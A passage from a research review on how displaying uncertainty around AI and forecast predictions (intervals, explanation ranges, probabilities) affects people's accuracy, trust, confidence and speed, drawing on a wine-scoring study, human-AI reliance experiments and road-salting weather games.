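Adding a ± to each contribution made inspectors about 20 percent slower without making them more accurate. The drop from 12.6 to 12.0 correct decisions was not statistically significant. An extra three seconds per wine hardly matters for 15 wines, but the same delay would add 50 minutes to a review of 1,000 cases. The researchers had expected showing the extra uncertainty to reduce trust and confidence, but it didn't reduce either.

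Suppression raised the number of correct decisions by about 1.3 compared with the ordinary explanation. With a ± on the suppressed contributions, the gain was about 1.0 and not significant. Inspectors also gave narrower ranges for their own scores, trusted the system more, and found it more helpful, without taking longer.

The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers preregistered a different measure of quality, the distance between the inspector's own score and the wine's true score, and added the count of correct decisions later. On the preregistered measure, inspectors were off by about 8.1 points when they saw the ordinary explanation with ±, and by 0.86 points less with suppression. Suppression did not differ significantly from the ordinary explanation without ±. But when the researchers pooled the two suppressed displays and compared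 them with the two unsuppressed ones, suppression did clearly better on both measures.

The results varied with participants' tolerance of uncertainty. Before the trials, participants rated statements such as "The smallest doubt can stop me from acting", and the researchers used the ratings to split them into a more tolerant and a less tolerant group. When the contributions had a ±, the more tolerant group's own scores differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, and the less tolerant group's by 3.6. The less tolerant group was also much less confident with the ordinary explanation (0.64 against 1.81), and suppression raised its confidence to 1.86. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory because a few general survey questions only roughly indicate how someone copes with uncertainty at work.

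### Reading the worst end or the best end

The researchers also interviewed 12 people from a university, who thought aloud while judging one or two wines each. Two of them worked out the worst case by subtracting the alcohol contribution's ± from their estimate, because they wanted to be safe. One became surer about rejecting a wine after seeing how far its alcohol contribution could vary. Others instead accepted a wine because, as one put it, the score "has a chance to be above 50". That person added the ± to the estimate.

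The same range therefore moved people's decisions in opposite directions, which could help explain why it made no difference on average. Someone who always used the worst end would reject all 29 wines whose intervals crossed the threshold, and someone who always used the best end would accept all 29. Half of the 30 wines should have been accepted, so either habit would give the right answer on only 15 or 16. The inspectors in the main experiment averaged 12 correct decisions out of 15 with the same kind of display, so most of them can't have followed either habit consistently.

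Using the worst end can be reasonable if a false accept is much worse than a false reject. But the bonus in the main experiment counted both mistakes equally, and the interviewees earned no bonus, so those who wanted to be safe had decided for themselves that a false accept was worse.

One interviewee used a range to justify what she already believed. The background table had led her to expect that a wine with little vinegar taint would gain points for it, but the system gave that property a contribution of −0.1 ± 1.0. She reasoned that the ± allowed her to assume a positive contribution, and raised her score for the wine by a full point. Only the upper end of the range supported that increase, and the lower end was just as likely.

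Another interviewee counted the same uncertainty twice. He had already seen ± 1.9 on the score, and when the contributions appeared with their own ranges, he widened his estimate further, although the new numbers only showed where the 1.9 came from. Someone else found this breakdown the main benefit, because she had assumed that the 1.9 was "a random estimation of uncertainty" until she saw which readings produced it. In the main experiment, however, understanding the number better did not lead to better decisions.

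### A system that was always on the right side

The researchers chose only wines for which the system's score was on the same side of 50 as the true score. Anyone who accepted the wines the system scored above 50 and rejected the rest would have been right on all 30, so every mistake in the experiment came from an inspector who overruled the system. Each screen included a warning that encouraged this, saying that the system might be wrong and that inspectors might not want to copy its score.

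The system in the wine experiment made no wrong predictions, so any display that made inspectors follow it more often, for whatever reason, would raise their accuracy, and one that made them warier could only lower it. Putting a ± on each contribution might help inspectors catch wrong predictions, but the experiment could not test this.

The inspectors would also have had trouble catching an error by the system. They saw the same five readings it did, and their background table came from the researchers' analysis of how the rating varied with each property, so they had little outside knowledge to add.

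The benefit of suppression would probably be much smaller with a realistic system. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases, and inspectors agree with it in a share g of cases whether or not it is right. Their accuracy is

a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g).

If a display raises g, the rate at which people agree with the system, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) times the increase. In the experiment the system was always on the right side of the threshold (a = 1), so the rise in agreement from 84 to 93 percent produced an equal rise in accuracy. If errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, a median error of 4 points would mean a standard deviation of about 6. A system whose scores were about 2 points from the threshold would then be on the right side only about 63 percent of the time, and the same rise in agreement would increase accuracy only from about 59 to about 61 percent. If the system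 were right half the time, the rise in agreement would not change accuracy, and if it were right less often, accuracy would fall.

Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They expect suppressed explanations with ± to produce misplaced trust when the prediction is wrong, but leave that question to future research. They controlled for correctness because they thought lay users would need feedback and many trials to learn when a system fails.

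The experiment also can't show whether intervals help at all, because every display included them. Even the display with no explanation had a ± on the score and on the noisy readings. The experiment tested whether people benefit from seeing the same uncertainty again, divided among the inputs.

### Does suppression inform people or reassure them?

Suppression arguably gives people better information, because an unreliable measurement deserves less weight than a reliable one. If the true value varies between wines with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in its reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate of a wine's true distance from the average is the reading's distance multiplied by 1 / (1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. An explanation that fully accounted for the noise would therefore cut that reading's contribution by about a fifth. It could reasonably cut more if another reading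 that was exact carried some of the same information.

Some of the cuts in the study were much larger. The tutorial wine lost about half of its alcohol contribution. One interviewee saw another wine's alcohol contribution go from −6.1 to −0.1 and objected that the alcohol reading was still far from that of a good wine. The reading was moderately noisy and had almost disappeared from the explanation, although the model still depended on it. Another interviewee wanted contributions suppressed by no more than half, because she couldn't tell whether the new ones were accurate.

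People's comments suggest that suppression often worked by reassuring them. One person stopped paying attention to the noise in the readings and said, "I just assume the system already accounts for it". The system did not account for it, since only the explanation had changed. Another felt more confident because the score stayed above 50 even after he subtracted the new, smaller ±. Suppression had narrowed the interval he saw so that it no longer crossed 50, although the instruments and the model were the same.

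The ranges that inspectors stated for their own scores support the same conclusion. With the ordinary explanation, their ranges were about 1.2 times as wide as the system's. On the sample screens, that would be between ± 2 and ± 4, but inspectors' scores were off by around 8 points on average. Their ranges were already much too narrow, and suppression made them about a fifth narrower. Suppression may have improved inspectors' decisions while making them worse at judging how far off their scores could be. Their general confidence rose with their accuracy, but an agreement scale can't show whether it rose by the right amount.

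The way the researchers chose the wines may also have favoured suppression. The system's scores were always on the correct side of the 50-point threshold, so a score of 52 could be 4 points off only if the true score was 56. The system's scores for about half of the wines must therefore have been too close to 50. Moving the displayed scores away from the threshold would tend to make them more accurate and the correct side more obvious. Suppression moved the tutorial wine from 52.3 to 52.6, and three interviewees raised their estimates after it moved a score further above 50. With an unselected set of wines, moving scores away from the threshold would also make wrong predictions look more convincing.

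To keep the benefit without falsely reassuring people, a designer could retrain the model with a penalty for relying on noisy readings. The smaller ± would then accurately describe the model's predictions. In simulations, this retraining could make the model's scores steadier and more accurate under noise, but too strong a penalty made them less accurate. The researchers did not test the retrained model with people.

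### Earlier experiments with sensing systems

Researchers had been asking whether to show sensor uncertainty since the early 2000s, when they began building devices that guess what a user is doing. They mostly showed users a probability or a colour, and no intervals. Their results are mixed, partly because users differed in how much information they already had.

Displaying uncertainty worked well in a memory test that Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele describe in *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*. Twenty-four students briefly saw a list of ten numbers between 1 and 20. A computer then gave them a tip by marking numbers in red. It marked each number on the list with probability p and each of the others with probability 1 − p, where p was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. In some rounds the students saw how reliable the tip was.

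The reliability should have affected their choices. One group gained 1 point for each correct number and lost 2 for each wrong one, so a number was worth choosing only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of being on the list. For a student who remembered none of the list, a red number had a chance of p, so that student should have followed a tip with p = 0.9 and ignored one with p = 0.6. The students also remembered some of the numbers, and could combine that memory with the tip. Showing the reliability increased the number of correct choices, most of all with the better tips, and had little effect on the number of wrong ones. In a second experiment, ten students packed numbered sensors into a box with the help of similar tips. Antifakos and colleagues found that showing the reliability again increased the number of correct choices and had no significant effect on the number of wrong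 ones, but the gain was not significantly larger with the better tips.

Showing the reliability may not explain all of the improvement. When the students could see the reliability, it stayed the same for a whole block of trials, but when it was hidden, it changed at random from trial to trial. Tips may be easier to use when their reliability is constant, even if it isn't shown.

In *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues (2005) studied a phone that chooses its own ring setting. Fourteen students watched short videos of everyday situations, such as a lecture or a tram ride, and rated whether they would check the phone's choice. They were less inclined to check when they could see that the phone's confidence was 70 or 90 percent, but not when it was 50 percent. The experiment measured willingness to check and did not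 time anyone, although Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that a display of uncertainty can shorten a task.

In *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications*, Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues had eighteen students check forms that a phone had filled in with their personal details. On some forms, green, yellow or red marked how likely each entry was to be right. The colours did not help. On forms with two errors, students took 6.7 seconds and made mistakes on 12 percent of forms with the colours, compared with 6.3 seconds and 11 percent without. The abstract describes the colours as slightly harmful, but the results section reports no significant differences in time. The students knew their own names and addresses, so they could check every field directly and had little need for the colours.

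The colours may still have misled some students. When one error was in a red field and the other in a green one, students made mistakes on 6 of 18 forms, and some found the red error but missed the green one. The sample is small, and all 18 students said they had paid no attention to the colours. But missing an error in a green field is the kind of mistake that suppression might cause, because people look less carefully at whatever the system presents as safe.

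Before co-writing the wine study, Lim worked with Dey to test explanations for applications that inferred a user's location or identified sounds. According to Wang and colleagues, Lim and Dey found that low uncertainty raised trust, but high uncertainty lowered it even when the application behaved correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore expected a ± on each contribution to reduce the inspectors' trust. It did not, perhaps because the inspectors had already seen the uncertainty in the score and knew that every wine was borderline.

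Later papers have not settled how people respond to noisy inputs. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) says that previous studies found that showing high input uncertainty can reduce users' confidence and trust too much. The wine experiment found no such drop from the extra ranges, but all of its displays showed input uncertainty, so it had no baseline without it. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using a tool that estimated their earnings, found that different ways of presenting uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly. The drivers saw uncertainty in the tool's estimates and could compare those estimates with what they earned. The wine inspectors could not make a similar comparison because they did not learn any wine's true score after the practice rounds.

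## Adding an interval to an AI's prediction: effects on accuracy, confidence and time

Unlike the wine experiment, several studies compared people who saw a prediction's uncertainty with people who did not, and the results are mixed. Most showed a single probability instead of an interval, and none tested only borderline cases, so they apply only indirectly to an item that scores 52.

### Accuracy

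Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that showing people an AI's uncertainty made their decisions slightly more accurate. Participants read short descriptions of people and judged their income, credit risk or school results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had earlier found no gain in accuracy, although participants followed the system more often when its confidence was high. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, laypeople tried to spot skin cancer in photographs, and showing them the system's confidence did not stop them from following wrong advice.

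| | Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 445 online | 72 online | 50, mostly young and well educated |
| Form of uncertainty | a picture of one probability | "correct N times out of 10" | a percentage or a frequency |
| System's accuracy on the test cases | 76 to 88 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
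| Closeness of the cases to 50 percent | a representative mix | spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent | average confidence of 88 percent |
| Result | small gain in accuracy (p = 0.049) | no significant change in accuracy | no significant change in overreliance |

In Marusich and colleagues' first experiment, about a third of the participants got no help, a third saw the system's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a probability. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a lot. Adding the probability raised it further, by about a quarter as much.

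Their second experiment, with 600 participants, compared four displays, which showed either a single probability or a range of probabilities, drawn with either a needle or dots. The researchers had predicted that the ranges would work better, but accuracy was about the same with all four. They conclude that the benefit of showing uncertainty holds for different displays. But every group saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether a range is better than a prediction alone.

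The researchers calculated each range much as in the wine study, by running 100 slightly altered copies of a case through the model. Like the wine study's ±, the range therefore leaves out most other reasons the prediction could be wrong.

The researchers describe their probabilities as well calibrated because they checked them against the true answers using the Brier score. A case's score is the average of (y − p)² over its copies, where p is the model's probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Correct predictions scored below about 0.25 and wrong ones scored above it. But this happens almost automatically, because (y − p)² is below 0.25 exactly when p is on the correct side of 0.5. The check doesn't test whether answers given a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time, as they should be in a calibrated system.

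As in the wine study, people could have become more accurate by agreeing with the system more often in general, rather than by spotting its mistakes. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the probability were more accurate than the system, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. The others would have done at least as well by copying every prediction.

### Why better reliance did not improve accuracy

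Zhang and colleagues' participants practised on 20 people from the 1994 US census and then judged 40 more. They read eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

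When people were not shown the system's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often whatever that confidence was. When they were shown it, they switched much more often if it was above 80 percent, and seemed to switch slightly less often if it was below 60 percent. Designers hope for this pattern, but it did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate.

An invented example shows how that can happen:

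| Out of 100 cases | System 95 percent confident | System 55 percent confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 82 | 35 |
| Only the system right | 13 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 3 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 28 |

When the system is 95 percent confident, the person and the system disagree on 16 cases. If the display makes the person switch to the system's answer on an extra 30 percent of those, the person gets about three more decisions right. When the system is 55 percent confident, they disagree on 37 cases, but each is right on about half of them, so someone who always switches gets only three more right than someone who never does. The experiment had nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could easily have missed effects this small.

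On their own, people in the experiment were right 65 percent of the time and the system 75 percent, and the system was more accurate at every level of confidence. Low confidence therefore encouraged people to rely on themselves in cases where they did no better than the system. The researchers also tried to give some participants an advantage by leaving marital status out of the model and telling them so, but this made no significant difference to how often they switched. Leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 percent, so knowing it gave people little to add.

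### When people can correct the system

People had more to add to the system's advice in the skin-cancer experiment. Each participant judged 15 photographs, three of which showed cancer, and gave a first answer before seeing the advice. One group saw no confidence figure. The others saw the system's raw confidence percentage, a percentage corrected to match how often the system was right, or the corrected figure written as a frequency.

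With the system's advice, accuracy rose from 53 to 67 percent, although someone who always followed the system would have reached 80 percent. Over 750 judgments, false alarms fell from 321 to 215, while missed cancers rose from 32 to 34.

The system was wrong about three photographs, and most people were initially right about two of them. When people started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they gave up their answer 44 percent of the time without a confidence figure, and 50, 61 and 57 percent of the time with the three confidence displays, respectively. These differences were not significant.

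The three displays had little chance of helping because the system was confident about those two photographs, with a raw confidence of 94 percent for one and 82 percent for the other. The two photographs account for about 80 of the 86 times someone started out right and received wrong advice. A person who paid close attention to the confidence would have been more likely to give up a correct answer. People who saw the frequency were the only group whose switching clearly followed the system's confidence, and they took wrong advice as often as the others.

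A display of uncertainty can therefore help people correct a system only if they have information it lacks and the display shows low confidence in those cases. In Marusich and colleagues' experiments, as in the wine study, the people and the system had identical information. Participants in such experiments can still become more accurate by copying a system that is more accurate than they are. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting deception, which Zhang and colleagues discuss as an extreme example, the system was right 87 percent of the time and people alone were right 51 percent of the time. Extra information about the system made people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose.

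*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) describes two experiments in which the person and the system were more evenly matched. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that when people and a system were about equally accurate alone, showing the prediction with its confidence made them more accurate together. Qiaoning Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that ran the census experiment, found gains when the person and the system had different expertise. In that experiment, each partner was either always right about a case or guessing at random.

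Papantonis and Belle's experiment again used the census data, this time asking whether someone earned more than $100,000. It had 112 participants according to the methods section, but 120 according to the abstract. One group saw only the model's prediction, and the others saw progressively more: its probability, then how well the model did on each kind of answer, then an explanation. The researchers chose some cases where the model's confidence was below 65 percent and others where it was above 80 percent. Accuracy rose mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident.

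This is discouraging for reviewers of borderline cases if the system is equally uncertain about all of them. But a score close to the threshold doesn't always mean low confidence. In the earlier example of two items scoring 52, accepting the item with the precise score was much safer than accepting the one with the rough score. An interval could show an unsure reviewer which score to rely on. Papantonis and Belle's result suggests that this would help, although they tested probabilities, not intervals.

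### Intervals can make a prediction more persuasive

McGrath and colleagues found signs that people are less wary of a prediction when they see its uncertainty. They asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants saw each apartment's size and number of bedrooms, made a first estimate, and then revised it after seeing a model's prediction.

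One group saw only the predicted rent. The others also saw a curve of possible rents: a narrow bell curve (standard deviation 80), a wide bell curve (standard deviation 250), a lopsided curve, or a curve with two peaks. People who saw no curve ended up farthest from the model's predictions, and those who saw the narrow curve ended up closest. People who saw the curve with two peaks ended up at least as close to the prediction as those who saw no curve, even though that curve showed the predicted rent to be unlikely.

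McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing a model's uncertainty makes people agree more with its predictions, whatever the shape or width of the uncertainty. The evidence is weak, because the differences among the five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The experiment also cannot show whether more agreement was a good thing. The researchers drew the uncertainty curves by hand and treated the model's prediction as the true rent when calculating the bonus, so copying the model always counted as correct, however uncertain it looked.

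*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) provides much stronger evidence. It reports 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most of the studies asked for forecasts of sports results, one asked about deaths from COVID-19, and another asked about the preferences of people who had taken an earlier survey. Participants made their own estimate and then saw an adviser's estimate, with or without an interval. In most studies, they chose which estimate to submit for a bonus. The task had no threshold, and the questions were not borderline cases.

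In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more often when it included an interval, and the difference was significant in seven. The difference was about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In the study of preferences, people chose the adviser's estimate 34.8 percent of the time without an interval, 40.6 percent with a 75 percent interval, and 40.8 percent with a 95 percent interval.

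The 75 percent interval and the wider 95 percent interval described the same uncertainty, so people should respond to them in the same way. The similar results for the two intervals are therefore not evidence that people ignored how uncertain the adviser was. A better test of whether people notice uncertainty would compare precise and imprecise advice, using the same percentage for both intervals.

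The results also depended on whether a person's own estimate lay inside the interval. These are the figures for the 95 percent interval in the study of preferences:

| Participant's own estimate | Chose the adviser without seeing an interval | Chose the adviser after seeing the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the interval | 31.7 percent | 28.2 percent |
| Outside the interval | 36.3 percent | 46.3 percent |

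The rise for people whose own estimate was outside the interval was clearly significant, but the small fall for people inside it was not. The COVID-19 study had a similar pattern, except that the fall was significant. An interval may therefore work partly by showing people that their own estimate is implausible. In the earlier example, the reviewer judges an item to be worth 46 when the model scores it 52. The reviewer's figure is outside 52 ± 5 but inside 52 ± 10. Deferring to the model in the first case and keeping to their own judgment in the second would roughly match the result of weighting the two estimates.

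People can respond this way and still be misled, because the interval may be wrong. In the study of preferences, the researchers set the adviser's estimate at the true answer, or 5 or 11 above or below it, with all five versions equally likely. The 95 percent intervals extended at most 10 on each side, so they excluded the true answer in the two versions where the estimate was off by 11. Their real coverage was therefore about 60 percent, but they still made the advice more persuasive.

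Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's estimates were random, and participants' own estimates were more accurate. Adding an interval still raised the share who chose the adviser's estimate from 31.1 to 35.4 percent. Another study compared good advice with random advice, and the interval had about the same effect for both.

### When persuasion helps

More persuasive predictions improve accuracy when the system is usually right in the cases where people would otherwise override it. By the formula used for the wine study, if people agreed with the system 3 percentage points more often, whether or not it was right, accuracy would rise by about 1.9 points if the system is right 82 percent of the time, but by 0.3 points on borderline cases where it is right 55 percent of the time. The result is worse if the people who switch to the system's answer are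 mostly those who knew something useful.

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* that people's decisions could be more accurate when the system appeared more certain than it should, because they trusted it more. Overstating certainty could help when the system is much better than its users, but in borderline cases it would hide the information a reviewer needs to decide which items to check.

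People who see a confidence figure tend to act on it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people each accept or reject eight loan requests. Participants relied more on the system and reported less mental effort when its confidence was high. But the study compared high confidence with low confidence, not showing confidence with hiding it. Requests that are easy for the system may also be easier for people, which could explain some of the difference in effort.

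Similar problems could arise with language models, which can put a range or an expression of doubt into an answer without calculating anything. Gaertig and Simmons presented their intervals in ordinary sentences, sometimes from a statistical model and sometimes from a human adviser, and the sentences were persuasive even when the advice was random. They did not test chatbots, but if people respond to chatbots in the same way, an invented range could make a wrong answer more convincing. Developers should therefore measure how often a model's ranges contain the true value before encouraging it to state them.

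### Confidence

In Marusich and colleagues' first experiment, people rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Their confidence tracked their accuracy most closely when they saw the probability, less closely when they saw only the prediction, and least closely when they had no help. So people were best at telling their good decisions from their bad ones when they saw the probability. But a five-point scale, like the agreement scale in the wine study, can't show whether their confidence was too high or too low. In the second experiment, ranges and single probabilities gave similar results.

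The form of the display may affect confidence even when it doesn't affect decisions. In the skin-cancer experiment, when people agreed with the system and both were wrong, those who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw the raw percentage became 10 points more confident, while those who saw the frequency became 2.5 points less confident. This result is encouraging but rests largely on one of the 15 photographs, the only one on which most people shared the system's mistake.

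Lower confidence is harder to interpret in Rollwagen and colleagues' study of nurse scheduling, which tested 16 experts (12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses). They used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to find the days when the schedule needed changing. Their average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the forecasts alone and 3.94 when the forecasts had 95 percent prediction intervals. When the screen also showed how past forecasts had turned out, the average was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

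Adding intervals did not significantly change participants' performance. They found the days that needed action almost perfectly with every display, partly because the interface highlighted those days. The intervals could therefore hardly improve performance on that task, and participants were probably wrong to become less confident about it. But the versions with intervals also included two extra questions, which asked for the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts, and participants often got these wrong. They rated their confidence only once per version, so they may have become less confident because these questions were harder.

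People can also learn a general level of confidence from a system. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more, seeing a system's prediction after each, and finally another set without help. The system was right about 94 percent of the time. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for that accuracy, another saw probabilities that matched it, and a third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

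Only the overcautious probabilities improved people's calibration when they later worked alone. The typical gap between a stated probability and how often the answer was right started at about 25 percentage points. It fell to about 20 in this group and hardly changed in the other two. At first, novices gave very high or very low probabilities almost half the time, although they were right on only about 70 percent of cells. Seeing a more cautious system made them more cautious, but they did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. Their accuracy improved by 3 or 4 points, about as much as in the other groups.

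An interval could have a similar effect if it makes people less sure of every decision. This would help a reviewer who starts out too confident and harm one who doesn't. The blood-cell experiment can't show which would happen with borderline scores, because it used probabilities and measured people's later judgments without the system. Li and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found that people's self-confidence moved toward the average confidence of the system they were using. This worsened calibration for the majority, who were overconfident to begin with.

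### Time and mental effort

Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily slow people down. In Marusich and colleagues' first experiment, response times did not differ significantly between people who got no help, a prediction, or a prediction with a probability. In their second experiment, people who saw a range took about as long as people who saw a single probability. But adding a ± to each contribution made the wine inspectors about 20 percent slower. This may be because they had more figures to read, since the wine display added a separate range for each measurement, while Marusich and colleagues' displays showed the uncertainty of a single prediction.

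The extra time could be useful if people spend it thinking. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 laypeople estimated house prices with an interactive chart, a model's predictions, or predictions with their uncertainty. Seeing the uncertainty seemed to make people reason more carefully and to reduce their overreliance on the model. The study was small and qualitative, so it gives some evidence of how people can use uncertainty but less of how often they do.

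Intervals may also affect people only when they have attention to spare. McGrath and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which intervals around a prediction increased trust only when mental load was low. If the same is true at work, a display that convinces reviewers in a quiet test could have little effect when they face a long queue of cases. An experiment that gives people 40 cases and pays them for accuracy would not reveal this.

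### Experts who hardly respond to the score

An interval can do little if people barely use the prediction itself. In a field experiment covering 19,545 admissions applications, experts made nearly the same decisions whichever of two models' scores they saw. Adding an interval to a score might affect decisions even less than replacing the score did.

But the experts in the experiment saw no intervals, so it can't answer the question. An interval might have made them pay more attention to the scores, as it made Gaertig and Simmons's participants follow advice more often. It might also have helped them see which scores to ignore. The results also may not apply to non-experts. An experienced admissions reader can form a view from the application, while a novice may have little to go on beyond a score of 52 and a threshold of 50.

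## Forecasts and unequal costs: the road-salting experiments

Most of the experiments so far counted both kinds of mistake equally, in which case an interval adds little to a point prediction. Weather researchers have tested people on decisions where one mistake costs several times as much as the other. Their participants are mostly students and online workers with no training in meteorology. They see a temperature from a weather model, compare it with a fixed threshold (freezing, 32°F) and choose between two actions. A participant who sees a forecast of 34°F is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees a score of 52 when the threshold is 50. But people have a lifetime of experience with wrong weather forecasts, and few have that experience with loan scores, so applying the results to other systems is an inference.

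### The game

Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington has run most of these studies, using a computer game it adapted from Roulston, Bolton and colleagues' *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (2006). LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, fully describes the three experiments in Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012).

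The player manages winter road maintenance for a town. On each of 120 days, the player sees a forecast of the overnight low, rates how far to trust it, and decides whether to pay $1,000 to salt the roads. The screen then shows the actual low. If it is 32°F or below and the roads are untreated, the player pays a $6,000 penalty. The budget is $36,000 for each of four 30-day months, so someone who salts every night finishes with $24,000. LeClerc paid students $1 in cash for each $1,000 they finished with above $24,000.

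By the decision rule given earlier, salting pays when the probability of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 16.7 percent. The game used whole percentages, so the best policy was to salt at 17 percent or more.

All the forecasts were between 32 and 37°F, so every night was a borderline case. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 degrees in half of the game and 6.5 degrees in the other half. The probabilities were reliable. When they were between 10 and 16 percent, for instance, it froze on about 11 percent of nights.

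### Showing the chance of freezing

The first experiment compared a temperature alone with three additions: a percentage chance of freezing, the same chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100, or advice on whether to salt. The analysis covers 284 students. The main results come from the 150 who started with the more accurate forecasts:

| | Temperature alone | With advice | With a percentage | With "N out of 100 days" |
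| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cost per night, more accurate forecasts | $140 | $127 | $91 | $89 |
| Extra cost per night, less accurate forecasts | $521 | $459 | $355 | $320 |
| Salted when the chance was 10 to 16 percent (a mistake) | 30% | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| Did not salt when it was 17 to 23 percent (a mistake) | 51% | 51% | 65% | 54% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.14 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 2.82 |

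"Extra cost" is the expected cost of a student's choices minus that of the best policy. Using expected costs removes the effect of luck. Students made significantly better decisions when given the chance of freezing, stated either way, than when given the temperature alone. Results for the two ways of stating it did not differ significantly.

Yet the students were far from the best policy. On the nights with more accurate forecasts, the best policy cost an average of $924, and salting every night cost $1,000. Always salting would therefore have had an extra cost of only $76, less than that of any group. On the nights with less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26 percent, so always salting was the best policy. In the road-ice calculation by Berrocal and colleagues, a manager could also get most of the possible saving without looking at a forecast.

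The pay scheme discouraged students from playing this way. Salting every night earned no cash, and finishing below $24,000 carried no cash penalty, so gambling was more attractive to a student than it would be to a real road manager. Many students had also used up their budgets by the final month, so LeClerc excluded that month and its matched month from the main comparison.

Near the break-even point, showing students the percentage mostly changed which mistakes they made. They salted less often when they didn't need to, but they also left more roads untreated when the chance of freezing was 17 to 23 percent. Most of the saving came from riskier nights, when mistakes are more expensive. Leaving the roads untreated costs an average of $200 more than salting if the chance of freezing is 20 percent, but $1,700 more if it is 45 percent.

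Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn had reached a similar result with a similar game in *Uncertainty forecasts improve decision making among nonexperts* (2009). People made better decisions overall with uncertainty estimates, but according to LeClerc, showing them the chance of freezing did not help when freezing was unlikely but salting was still the better choice.

The students seem to have understood the percentages but used the wrong cut-off. When LeClerc asked about their strategy, those who reported a cut-off gave an average of about 31 percent, or 27 days out of 100, instead of 17. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a probability described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. An interval would not have solved this problem, because it shows how uncertain a prediction is but not how sure the user needs to be before acting.

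The temperature alone also contained much of the same information. Within each half of the game, its correlation with the chance of freezing was about −0.9. A rule such as "salt at 35°F or below", with the right temperature filled in, would probably have come close to the best policy. Students partly worked this out, as the cut-off they reported most often was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. No group in the experiment received such a rule, so we can't tell how much the probability would have added to it.

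### When the forecasts got worse

The benefit of showing the probability is clearer when forecast reliability changes. Suppose a forecast of 35°F means a 20 percent chance of freezing. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.6 degrees. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of freezing to about 34 percent, although the forecast is still 35°F. A manager should therefore salt more often when forecasts above freezing become less reliable, just as the right decision differed between the precise and rough scores of 52.

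Students who saw the probability salted more often when the forecasts were less accurate, while the others salted less often. LeClerc compared nights with the same forecast temperatures on which salting was the right choice at both levels of accuracy. Students who saw the probability salted on 64 percent of these nights when the forecasts were more accurate and on 72 percent when they were less accurate. Among students who saw only the temperature, or the temperature with advice, the share fell from 63 to 58 percent, even though they could see that the forecasts were missing by more.

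Showing the probability also raised students' trust in the forecasts, both at the start and after the forecast errors grew. But trust fell in every group as the errors grew, and the fall was not significantly smaller among students who saw the probability. LeClerc calls uncertainty estimates "a sort of insulation against distrust", which is too strong for this result.

The order of the forecasts mattered too. For the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the form of the forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. When the forecasts later improved, these students rated their trust at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen the accurate forecasts first. The improvement from showing the probability therefore appeared in only about half the sample. Seeing less accurate forecasts first may make people ignore a system's uncertainty as well as its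 predictions.

### Evidence for intervals

None of Joslyn and LeClerc's three experiments tested an interval. The direct evidence comes from Roulston and colleagues' original game, in which some players saw how likely the temperature was to fall within one standard error of the forecast. The standard error here is the typical size of a forecast's error, and the range contains about 68 percent of outcomes. According to LeClerc, both these players and those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than players who saw only the forecast temperature.

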